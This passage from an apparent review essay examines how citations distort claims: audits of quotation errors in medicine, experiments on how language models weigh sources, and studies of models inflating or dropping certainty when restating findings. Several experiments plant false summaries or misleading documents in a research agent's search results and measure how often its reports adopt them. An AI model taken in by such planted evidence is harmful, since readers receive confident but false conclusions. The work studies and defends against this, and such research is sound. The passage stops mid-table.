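Cases like these show how distortion happens, but not how common it is, because researchers rarely trace a claim back unless it is important or looks suspicious. Auditors can estimate a rate by taking a sample of citations and checking each one against its source. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 such audits, which covered 32,074 quotations from 1984 to 2022. A quotation here means any claim for which an author cites a source, with or without quotation marks. The pooled error rate was 16.9% (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%).

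| Kind of error | Definition | Example | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | The source seriously conflicts with the claim or does not support it at all | A statement about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome, citing sources that never mention the syndrome | 8.0% |
| Minor | A slip too small to contradict the claim | "42 patients", where the source has 42 abscesses in 40 patients | 7.8% |
| Secondary | The source only cites the evidence | A review cited for a figure from someone else's study | 5.3% |

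The three rates add up to more than 16.9% because they come from different sets of audits. Each rate also depends on the auditors' judgement. For example, a post on The Scholarly Kitchen about Greenberg's paper says the claim is about Alzheimer's patients, when the patients had inclusion body myositis. Auditors could reasonably disagree about whether that is a major error.

Baethge and Jergas found no trend over time. Their estimate from ten years earlier was higher, at 25.4% (Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*), but many audits report errors per reference, which inflates the rate because authors often cite one reference several times. When Baethge and Jergas estimated the missing numbers of quotations and recalculated the older result, it fell to 17.0%. Mogull had made a similar correction in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*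 and arrived at 14.5%. The correction may go too far, because audits that needed it had a rate of 12.7%, compared with 21.5% for the others.

An average is also a poor guide to any particular claim. Baethge and Jergas calculate that a new audit could plausibly find a rate from 5% to 46%. Rates for individual cited papers vary even more. *Bibliometric Analysis and a Call for Increased Rigor in Citing Scientific Literature* reports an inaccuracy rate of 70% for citations of one paper on folic acid and 12.3% for citations of 19 other papers from the same laboratory.

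These audits also miss some of the worst distortions. An author could accurately cite the four supportive papers on beta amyloid and ignore the six critical ones, or accurately quote a worthless study, without making a quotation error. Most of the audits covered research articles in journals, so the rates for white papers, news stories and even reviews could be quite different.

It is harder to measure whether one writer's error affects the next. Chen and colleagues have made the largest attempt. They paired 13 million citing sentences with the closest matching finding in the cited paper and had a language model score how well the two agreed, from 1 to 5. Scores were lower when authors cited both an original paper and an intermediary that also cited it. The less faithful the intermediary had been, the less faithful the later authors were. This supports the idea that errors pass along citation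 chains, but the scores are crude. In one pair presented as highly faithful, with a score of 4.1, the cited finding is that music before birth "is associated with" fewer autistic-like behaviours, while the citing sentence says it might prevent them. A measure that rates this pair as highly faithful will miss much of the certainty inflation that matters most in laundering.

Baethge and Jergas say their estimate may be among the last largely unaffected by AI, which makes it a useful baseline for medicine. But it is an error rate per quotation, whereas many tests of AI tools count reports with at least one error. If each quotation has an 8% chance of a major error, independently of the others, an article with 30 quotations has a 92% chance of containing at least one. So Yu and colleagues' finding that many AI-written reports contained unsupported claims does not show that the agents were less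 accurate than human authors.

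## Experiments on how language models weigh sources

To combine conflicting sources of different quality well, a language model has to tell strong sources from weak ones and use that distinction in its answer. Experimenters can test these abilities separately. They ask the model to judge the quality of a source shown on its own, then change that source in a longer prompt, keep everything else the same, and see whether the answer changes.

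### Which sources sway a model

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, ran an early test with real web pages that disagreed on questions such as whether aspartame causes cancer. They showed a model one passage for yes and one for no, and counted how often its answer agreed with each. Relevance to the question mattered most. Models agreed with a passage more often after edits that made it look more relevant without adding evidence, but adding scientific references usually made no difference or reduced agreement. When the models rated how convincing single passages were, their ratings had little to do with which passages swayed their answers. GPT-4 and Llama 2, two of the models tested, are long out of date, but later experiments found similar mismatches.

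Wan and colleagues removed web addresses and dates, so the passages rarely identified their publishers. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) studied how the publisher affects which claim a model accepts. They tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 7,440 pairs of tables. Both tables in a pair described the same invented person, building or event but differed in one detail, such as the person's profession, and the model had to pick one version. Because the subjects and sources were fictional, the model could not rely on memory or on a real newspaper's reputation.

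Schuster and colleagues measured a model's preference by comparing its answers with and without source names. Suppose a model gives version A a probability of 50% when neither table names a source. If the probability rises to 62% when A comes from a government agency and B from a social media user, the model's preference for the agency is 12 percentage points. They averaged this shift over all the pairs, showing each in both orders because models often favour whichever option comes first.

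All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one with none. Government agencies ranked highest overall, followed by newspapers and then individuals, whether private persons or social media users. Eleven of the models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to either kind of individual. The models also tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. When asked directly which of two sources was more credible, models contradicted the preference shown in their other answers in 38 of 195 comparisons.

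Forcing the models to choose could exaggerate these preferences, since a sensible reader might decline to choose between two unsupported claims. Schuster and colleagues therefore repeated the test with "Can't be answered" as an added option. Most models seldom used it, although Qwen2.5-32B gave it an average probability of 59% when the tables named no source. The ranking of sources stayed the same in 11 of the 13 models.

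Real names have similar effects. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models pairs of articles with the same content but attributed to different outlets or journals. Some preferences were sensible. The *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of its comparisons when the papers were about health and 19% when they were about computer vision. Others depended on how the source's name was written. GPT-4.1-Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name but only 53% of the time under its handle on X. Telling models to ignore the source mostly failed to remove these preferences.

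Favouring institutions is reasonable when nothing else is known, but in a citation chain it can make a claim seem better supported than it is. If these preferences carry over to research reports, models would give Acme's figure more weight once the consultancy repeated it.

### Repetition can outweigh the source

Schuster and colleagues then paired one table from a government agency with a conflicting version from social media and varied how often the social media version appeared.

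| Social media version | Average change in preference | Additional source? |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables, from two users | 33.9 points | Yes |
| The same table twice, from one user | 30.0 points | No |
| One table that names both users | 6.2 points | Yes |

In the first two cases, every model came to favour social media over the government. In the third, the models kept their original preference. A second user might provide some evidence, so a small change would be reasonable in the first and third cases, but one user repeating the same table adds no evidence. The models' answers depended mainly on the number of tables, and hardly at all on how many people they came from. Psychologists have found something similar in people, who tend to rate a statement as more accurate if they have seen it before.

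Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found that 18.9% of 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019 had a near-copy at another outlet. They then showed four models 80 false claims about invented people. When a claim appeared in three identical reports from different outlets instead of one report, the share of claims accepted rose from 6% to 71% for Llama 3.2 and from 21% to 90% for phi4, both small models. Adding a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story made no significant difference for either model.

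Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, did better with copies. Its acceptance rate rose only from 64% to 76%, a difference that could be due to chance, and it accepted none of the claims when the note was present. But it accepted every claim when the three reports used different words, and 36% even with a note saying that they were rewrites of one story. This is worrying for citation chains because writers and AI tools usually paraphrase. Since the people were invented, none of the models could know whether a claim was true, so the mistake was treating reprints as confirmation rather than accepting a claim in itself.

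The way software divides a page can affect how much weight a language model gives it. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) gave four small models the same 160 words either as one record or as four. Splitting a source into four records raised its influence by 10 to 33 percentage points. Many search tools cut long pages into passages before passing them to a model, so a long page might gain weight over a short one. However, the study tested only models with up to about 8 billion parameters.

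### Noticing a flaw and relying on the source anyway

Preferring certain publishers is a shortcut, and a careful reader would also check what the source reports. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested whether models do this when a source's statistics are impossible. Six models read a workplace message thread in which four sources estimated a company's customer retention, the return on an advertising campaign or the prevalence of a disease. Each model then gave its own estimate. The experimenters varied whether one source, which they called the focal source, gave only its number, described a plausible method, or added statistics that were either valid or impossible.

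In the retention scenario, for example, an analyst reported a 95% confidence interval of 48.97% to 49.03% from 2,400 customers. A confidence interval shows how far an estimate might be off by chance. With 2,400 customers, it should be about 4 percentage points wide. An interval only 0.06 points wide would require millions of customers.

Pradhan and Goley measured each model's reliance on the focal source with a Source Preference Index:

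(model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (focal source's figure − average of the other sources)

An index of 0 means that the model kept to the other sources' figure, and 1 means it adopted the focal source's. In one trial, the other sources put retention at about 82% and the focal source, an analyst, put it at 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the narrow interval suspicious in its reasoning but said it would estimate 52–55%, which gives an index between 0.82 and 0.91.

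When the focal source disagreed with all the others, valid statistics increased its influence on the models beyond what a description of the method had achieved. Impossible statistics produced about 74% of that increase, averaged over the three scenarios. Yet the models could often name the exact flaw when they reviewed a claim on its own.

The results differ greatly between scenarios, which the average doesn't show. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.5. The last three columns show the focal source's share of the four sources' combined influence. Equal weighting would give 25%.

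| Scenario | Impossible statistic | Flaw named in isolation | No statistics | Valid | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | Confidence interval far too narrow | 100% | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Advertising | p-value below the lowest possible | 15% | 66% | 77% | 80% |
| Disease | Correlation too high for such noisy data | 96% | 74% | 75% | 84% |

In the retention scenario, Opus gave the impossible interval no credit, and Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 behaved almost identically. The fake precision did not mislead the models, though arguably they should have trusted the analyst less than if there had been no statistics, since somebody had miscalculated or invented the interval.

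A simpler explanation for the advertising result is that the models rarely detected the flaw. A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as strong if the campaign had no effect. The campaign ran in seven of 14 regions, which can be chosen in 3,432 ways, so the p-value could not be lower than about 0.0003, but the focal source reported 0.00003. No model identified this problem in more than 23% of its reviews, and three did so in 1% or fewer.

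The disease scenario is therefore the best evidence that models can detect a flaw in a source without giving the source less weight. Five of the six models identified the impossible correlation in at least 75% of reviews, yet the focal source had at least as much influence when it reported that correlation as when it reported a valid one. Pradhan and Goley also examined the internal activity of two open models. A simple classifier could use that activity to separate valid statistics from impossible ones when a claim appeared alone, but it did little better than chance when the claim appeared among four sources.

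The detection tests may overstate the models' ability to spot flaws, though, because when prompted for a statistical review, every model also criticised every valid claim. Part of the gap could exist because nobody had asked for a review in the message thread. In the retention scenario, the models with visible reasoning questioned the interval in 12% to 29% of trials. In the other two scenarios they questioned the statistic in 6% or fewer, and they usually endorsed the source even after raising a doubt.

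### When an agent meets one bad page

A deep research agent could do better than a model with a fixed set of sources, because it can search for more evidence. *DRNOISE* (2026), a set of 100 research tasks, tests whether agents do so. In one task, the agent must find which supplier had a current safety certificate on a certain date and delivered all its March shipments on time. No single document gives the answer, but the agent can work it out by combining certificates with delivery records. A second version of each task adds a short summary with a wrong answer, in this case the wrong supplier, to the documents the agent can search.

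Adding that summary cut accuracy by 66 to 88 percentage points for the four models that had done well without it. GPT-5.4 fell from 82% to 16%. The agent retrieved at least one of the genuine records in every run, but it averaged 4.5 searches, down from 7.1 without the summary. When GPT-5.4 received all the records and the false summary in one prompt, it answered 91 of the 100 questions correctly, so it could usually resolve the conflict once it had all the records. The agent had retrieved a complete set of records in only 10 of the 68 tasks where the summary turned a right answer into the false one. Stopping too early does not explain every failure, because in two of three runs that the researchers examined closely, the agent gave the false answer after retrieving evidence that refuted it.

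The design favours the false page because its claim is easy to quote, while the evidence for the true answer is scattered. When the researchers replaced one set of records with a report that stated the true answer, accuracy rose from 12% in the baseline run to 63%. But citation chains often create the same imbalance, because an unqualified statistic such as Acme's is easier to find and quote than the survey behind it.

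Long reports have the same weakness. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted credible-looking but misleading documents into the search results for 100 research tasks. They tested two open-source agents, each with three language models. None of the final reports reached the false conclusion without the documents, but an average of 54.7% did with one document. Adding more raised the rate only slightly, to a peak of 61.0% with three. Repetition may have mattered less than in the table experiments because often nothing directly contradicted the first document. Repetition mattered more for Google's Gemini Deep Research, whose rate rose from 27% with one document to 54% with three.

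Across the six open-source set-ups, agents adopted the false conclusion in 61.0% of reports when the document looked like a research paper and in 37.5% when it looked like a social media post. Attributing a document to a less authoritative institution lowered the rate from 61.0% to 46.2%. The agents adopted these conclusions even though Zhu and colleagues had kept only documents that five language models, including the three the agents used, all labelled misleading when asked to verify them separately.

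Accurate pages can also mislead an agent. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) added true pages that answered a slightly different question from the one the agent was given. For example, an agent looking for the official Best Picture winner might find a page about the film first announced as the winner. Across 12 combinations of models and tests, accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points on average and by 17.3 at most. In one combination, accuracy rose from 43.0% to 52.3%, and in at least one of those cases the agent had used the answer to the similar question as a clue. Telling GPT-5 mini to check every piece of evidence against the question's exact terms reduced how often it gave the answer to the similar question from 20.7% to 14.3%.

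This effect is much smaller than the effect of a false page, but it is closer to what happens in evidence laundering. A fact-checker would find nothing wrong with Acme's survey, because the error begins only when someone uses the survey to answer a question about companies in general.

In all three experiments, the researchers made sure the page was available to the agent. The results therefore show how often agents go wrong after exposure to such a page, but not how often an ordinary search leads to one.

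### What has changed in newer models

Most of these experiments used models that were no longer the best available by late 2026. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested 13 models, including one from the GPT-6 family. In one test, a source that had been right in seven of its last eight reports disagreed with a source that had been right in four of eight. The researchers swapped the two histories and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. A model that always sided with the source with the better record would switch its answer every time, an effect of 100 percentage points.

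| Model | Identified the better source | Effect of swapping the histories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

All six models could say which source had the better record, but only some used that knowledge. GPT-5.4 almost ignored the records, while GPT-6 Sol, a later model from the same company, followed them perfectly. A model can therefore make full use of the differences in quality it recognises, at least for this kind of information.

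GPT-6 Sol did less well at recognising when reports shared an origin. In another test, two people made the same report, and the researchers varied whether they relied on one original record or two. This changed GPT-5.4's choices by 75 points and GPT-6 Sol's by 42. In a second version, which also varied the sources' histories and the quality of the evidence, the effect was 70 points for GPT-5.4 and less than 1 for GPT-6 Sol. A model can therefore get better at using one sign of quality and still neglect another.

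Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested even newer models on problems with exact answers. Two sources each made three reports, every report had a 65% chance of being right, and the prompt stated how strongly reports from the same source depended on one another. If all six reports agree on a claim that was equally likely to be true or false beforehand, the probability that the claim is true is about 98% if the reports' errors are independent, but about 78% if each source only repeated its first report.

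When the errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probabilities without any special instruction. This was much better than Metales and colleagues saw in small models. But the problems were far tidier than a real search, where nobody tells the agent how closely its sources are related.

### Prompts, training and rearranged evidence

The easiest remedy is to ask the model to weigh sources more carefully. Schuster and colleagues told models to assess the credibility of the sources behind each option and not to let repetition influence their choice. These instructions weakened the effect of repetition, but in most cases not enough to restore the original ranking of sources.

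Pradhan and Goley tried three prompts. A general request to evaluate the sources critically had little effect. A request to verify the statistics reduced reliance on the focal source whether its statistics were impossible or valid. The third prompt was a checklist naming the checks needed, which users could write only if they already knew the flaw. The table shows the Source Preference Index before and after that checklist, calculated from the changes Pradhan and Goley reported.

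| Model | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompting produced general scepticism instead of discernment, because no model lost trust in impossible statistics without also losing some in valid ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a marginal exception, since its index fell by 0.01 for impossible statistics and rose for valid ones. The conclusion also seems a little too harsh. The difference in trust between valid and impossible statistics grew for every model, so the checklist did help models separate good evidence from bad. For GPT-5.4, nearly all the lost trust was in the impossible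 statistics. But the checklist also made the two larger Claude models rely much less on good evidence and made Qwen and OLMo rely more on bad evidence, so adding it to every prompt would be risky.

Agents show a similar pattern. On the *DRNOISE* tasks, a general instruction to verify evidence raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 12% to 28%. Telling it to distinguish summaries from underlying records raised accuracy to 67%, but the researchers had written that instruction with this particular trap in mind. Zhu and colleagues combined a warning at the start with a second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim. The share of reports with the false conclusion fell from 60–76%, depending on the model, to 15–62%. The second agent searched the same collection as the first, so it could find the misleading document again and accept it.

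Giving a model a rule for using the evidence can work better than warning it. In the test with swapped histories, Zhang and colleagues restated the relevant facts about each source just before Qwen3.5-27B made its choice, and the effect of the swap rose from 1 point to 26. Arranging the facts in a ledger made no further difference, but adding a rule about how to weigh them raised the effect to 64 points. The same changes made almost no difference to a smaller, 9-billion-parameter Qwen model.

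Having a model write out how much evidence it has can also help. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, gave nine open models the results of 64 coin tosses, either as a full list or as a count of heads and tails. They then added new tosses to see how easily each model changed its estimate. The old evidence should have counted as 64 tosses in both forms. Depending on the model, it counted as 20 to 53 tosses when listed and as 9 to 151 when summarised, and the largest models were no more accurate than the smallest. When a model first wrote the counts into its reasoning, the same evidence counted as 58 to 67 tosses in either form. This result is one more reason for a summary to keep the sample size, although research reports are much messier than coin tosses.

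Training can change a model's habits more directly. Schuster and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on a small set of examples to give the same answer when a table appeared twice as the original model gave when it appeared once. Together with a prompt about credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the model's original preference between sources. It also worked on kinds of sources that were not in the training examples. But Gemma-3-4B is a small model, and the test used the same sort of tables as the training, so the result doesn't show whether the method would work on paraphrased web pages.

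Another approach is to remove copies before the model sees them. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into a stream of 15,084 real news articles, used software to group reports that seemed to copy one another, and showed the model only one report from each group. phi4 then accepted 9% of the copied false claims, down from between 57% and 67%, but it also accepted 2.4 percentage points fewer true claims. Llama 3.2 accepted 10 points fewer true claims. But software that compared wording detected none of the articles that three language models had rewritten. A second method, which checked whether a report introduced any new names, caught most of the rewritten articles but recognised only 17% of real articles that drew on a shared source.

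Shao and colleagues also tested an instruction to count each source only once, which may seem safer when software cannot tell which reports share an origin. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed it exactly, and when the errors in reports from one source were independent, it made their answers about 21 percentage points worse, measured as root-mean-square error. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse when the reports were independent and better when they were copies. The rule's value depends on how the reports came about, which the prompt must state or the model must determine.

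## Experiments on how claims change when models restate them

After a model chooses its sources, it restates their findings in its own words, and it can drop a qualification each time.

| Version | Wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | "In 2019, among 412 nurses over 50, those who drank at least two cups of green tea a day had fewer migraines, which may reflect an effect of the tea." | |
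| First restatement | "Nurses over 50 who drank at least two cups of green tea a day had fewer migraines, possibly because of the tea." | The date and sample size are gone |
| Second restatement | "Green tea may prevent migraines in older nurses." | The dose is gone, the past has become the present, and a correlation has become a possible cause |
| Third restatement | "Green tea prevents migraines." | The population and the hedge are gone |

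The second restatement still contains "may", so an editor who checked only for hedges would approve it. But it omits the correlation, which the researchers were sure of, and keeps only the cause they were unsure of, leaving the last writer four words to cut.

### How often rewriting makes a claim sound surer

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how five models changed the certainty expressed in 397 one-sentence findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from radiology reports, including 400 with a marker of uncertainty such as "suggests". The models paraphrased all the sentences. They also rewrote the scientific ones as if for *The New York Times* and the radiology ones in simple language for a patient.

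Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, compared each rewrite with its original without knowing which was which. It rated on a five-point scale which text expressed the main finding with more certainty, then did so again with the order reversed. If the two ratings favored different texts, the pair counted as a tie. In one clear case, the rewrite changed a report's statement that the outline of the heart "appears top normal in size" to "The heart is a normal size."

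Most cases are harder to judge. Together, 129 people rated 240 of the pairs, and they agreed only weakly (Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-5.4-mini still matched the average human rating better than the typical person did, with a rank correlation of 0.47 compared with 0.34.

Certainty changed in 38% to 64% of the scientific paraphrases, 44% to 75% of the news rewrites and 13% to 38% of the medical rewrites, depending on the model. These figures include both increases and decreases. Most of the five models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, though Llama 3.3 70B lowered it more often in medical texts. Belem and colleagues also tested larger models on two of the tasks. The table shows increases and decreases separately, with decreases calculated by subtracting the increases from the total.

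| Model | News: surer | News: less sure | Medical paraphrase: surer | Medical paraphrase: less sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6% | 25.2% | 19.9% | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6% | 26.7% | 14.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 23.2% | 21.1% | 20.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |

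GPT-5.4 toned down news claims twice as often as it strengthened them, so having a model write news does not necessarily inflate claims. In the medical texts, every model in the table strengthened claims more often than it weakened them.

Averages also understate the problem for weak evidence, which careful authors tend to hedge. Four of the five original models made the most hedged scientific sentences sound more certain in 50% to 75% of cases, but made the most confident sentences sound less certain in only 20% to 50%.

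It is unclear why models strengthen claims when they restate them. Belem and colleagues tested whether models are more likely to strengthen claims they already accept and found no meaningful link. Shorter sentences did not fully explain the effect either. Models may have learnt the confident style of science journalism, or the people who rate answers during training may prefer decisive ones, but the experiments did not test these explanations.

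### Summaries that claim too much

A summary can also overstate a finding by dropping the limits on whom it applies to. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They called a conclusion generalised if it described a whole category without giving a quantity ("parental warmth is protective"), stated a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained such a conclusion. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries contained one.

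| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request that also forbade inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – |

Subtracting the 20 abstracts gives the range that Peters and Chin-Yee report for the three worst models, 26% to 73%. None of the Claude models differed significantly from the abstracts, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close to a significant difference, with 40 generalised summaries (p = 0.064). ChatGPT-4.5 produced 41 and did differ significantly (p = 0.047).

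Peters and Chin-Yee also compared GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with experts who had summarised the same 100 medical articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for clinicians. The models' odds of drawing a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times the experts'. Both the paper and Utrecht University's press release, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, describe this as nearly five times as likely, which treats odds as probabilities. If 40% of the experts' summaries had contained a generalised conclusion, the same odds ratio would put the models at 76%, less than twice the experts' rate. The press release also says that the models drew "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases, but Peters and Chin-Yee measured only whether conclusions were broader than the original, not whether they were wrong.

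Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion, although it seemed to help Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the instruction may backfire in the same way as telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this. Belem and colleagues had more success with a more specific instruction, which told models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original level of certainty. The share of news rewrites with altered certainty fell from 64% to 42%, and increases in certainty no longer clearly outnumbered decreases.

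There is conflicting advice about temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's wording is. Peters and Chin-Yee found 76% lower odds of a generalised conclusion at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7, but Belem and colleagues found more certainty distortion at 0 than at their usual setting of 1. The two studies used different models and measured different things, so neither result supports a general rule.

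### When a broader summary is fair

The psychologist Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that Peters and Chin-Yee chose an unusually cautious baseline. Abstracts in leading medical journals stay close to the data, while authors routinely generalise in the discussion sections of the same papers. He argues that readers expect a summary to help them make sense of a finding, so some broadening may be part of summarising it.

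Peters and Chin-Yee's own examples show that he is partly right. One abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that the results suggest coffee "does not significantly increase" them. This counts as an overgeneralisation because the tense changed, but it would hardly mislead anyone.

Language models can overstate a study's findings when they restate them. In a study of women who had had diabetes during pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers" the risk, which presents a correlation as a cause. Llama 3.3 70B, restating a different study, called the drug dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes. The paper's conclusion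 was that two specific weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, and it did not mention safety.

The 26% to 73% range therefore includes both harmless and serious edits, and separating them would take experts in each field. *Generics in science communication* (2026) compares how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret unquantified claims. It warns that chatbots may summarise findings more broadly than the experts who produced them would accept, but notes that DeepSeek-V3.1 often justified its broad readings with related findings or an established consensus.

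Even a justified broad claim causes problems in a citation chain when the cited source supports only part of it. If a model calls a drug safe because many studies support that conclusion, but cites only one 26-week trial, a reader who follows the footnote will find less evidence than the sentence implies. The next writer may then cite the trial for the broader claim.

Newer models have replaced all the ones that Peters and Chin-Yee tested. Grawitch tried Peters and Chin-Yee's prompts on their own article with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same generalisations did not reliably appear, but one article is too few to show that the problem has gone. When Belem and colleagues gave their five models whole academic abstracts, the models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims, raising it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. But Belem and colleagues measured certainty,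 not scope, and had not fully validated their method for long texts, so it is still unclear how often current models overgeneralise.

### People exaggerate too

Belem and colleagues cite three earlier studies for the estimate that people inflate around 30% of scientific findings when reporting them in the media. Two of those studies show how much the number depends on what researchers count.

*Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) found that 38% of news stories about correlational studies used stronger causal language than the paper. In a separate analysis, 27% of stories gave more direct advice. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) found that science news expressed more certainty than the paper in 33% of cases. The news was more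 general than the paper in 42.5% of cases and more specific in 28.5%.

The method of comparison also matters. Wührl and colleagues had people rate the certainty of the paper and the news report separately, so a careless rating of either could look like a change. Belem and colleagues used news reports from the same collection of findings but compared each pair directly, and found that certainty had changed, in either direction, in only 23.9% of pairs. By the same measure, the models changed the certainty of 44% to 75% of the findings they rewrote as news. The comparison is not entirely fair, because journalists had their own editorial aims and may have drawn on other information. Still, 23.9% is a better baseline than the 30% estimate for showing that models distort certainty more often than journalists do.

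People also pass on exaggerations when they restate claims. Sumner and colleagues found exaggerated causal claims in 80% of news stories when the press release contained such claims, and in 26% when it did not. Caveats were also much more common in the news when the press release included them. A later replication, *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, found exaggerated causal claims in 27% of press releases about correlational research.

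### Rewriting the same text many times

Researchers study longer chains with a version of the telephone game, in which each model sees only the text written by the one before. An early example, *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024), tracked the positivity, toxicity, difficulty and length of the texts. Wherever the texts started, they tended to drift towards particular values of these properties, called attractors.

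Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase their own output up to five times. In the scientific sentences, most of the change in certainty came with the first paraphrase. In the medical sentences, the share that expressed more certainty than the original kept growing, rising by a further 13 to 20 percentage points by the fifth paraphrase.

One possible reason is that the medical sentences had more hedges to lose, with 4.8 markers of uncertainty per 100 words compared with 1.5 in the scientific sentences. Sentences may also have kept getting surer after the plateau began. Belem and colleagues counted how many sentences had become surer, so a sentence that went from "may" to "probably" and then to "certainly" would count only once.

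Claims can also become less certain when models restate them. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, wrote ten texts about artificial sweeteners with the same facts but different levels of confidence, and passed each through 100 steps with Gemini 3.0 Flash. At every step, the model was told to share "the important parts" with the next agent. The texts' certainty scores, on a scale from 0 to 10, started between 2.4 and 7.2 and ended near 4.4. The most confident texts lost more certainty than the most hedged ones gained.

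This is evidence against the idea that models always inflate claims, but readers would still have trouble judging how strong a finding is, because speculative and well-established findings would be stated with about equal confidence. In related experiments, people rated the relayed texts as more credible than the originals, even though they remembered fewer facts from them.

### Whether numbers survive

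Ghafouri and Ferrara also relayed a 195-word news article about renovating libraries. About nine of its 26 details remained after 100 steps, and most of the loss happened in the first 20. The city's name always survived, and sums of money and quantities lasted well. Hedges typically disappeared after one step, and percentages and quotations within three.

The result for percentages may not apply to a claim such as Acme's. The article had only four percentages, and they were side details, such as opinion poll results. In "68% of companies", the percentage is the main point, so a model asked for the important parts would be more likely to keep it.

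A model can also keep a number but change what it refers to. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly translate a news story into Thai and back. In the original story, a lorry shed its load and wrecked a car worth £50,000. By the tenth round, a bus had received a $50,000 fine. By the hundredth, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation after a rock hit it. A fact-checker who only searched for "50,000" would miss these changes, because the figure appears in all three versions.

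Thai was the hardest of the six languages tested, and the model was small. Translation through French caused a much smaller loss of accuracy. Chains that only rephrased English text also lost accuracy. Stricter instructions reduced the loss.

A stronger model can pass on facts almost perfectly when given a clear instruction. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) wrote briefs of 12 facts each, including names, deadlines and quantities, and told models to pass on the complete brief six times. DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept at least 97% of the facts in all five formats tested, while Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, kept between 61% and 82%. Much of the loss in Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiment may therefore come from asking the model to select the important parts, which most summaries in a citation chain also ask for.

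### Do errors compound?

If errors compound as in the simple chain model, the share of intact claims should shrink by the same proportion in every round. Three of these experiments report enough figures to test this. The forecast below applies the first round's rate of loss to every later round.

| Experiment | Intact after first round | Forecast at the end | Observed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
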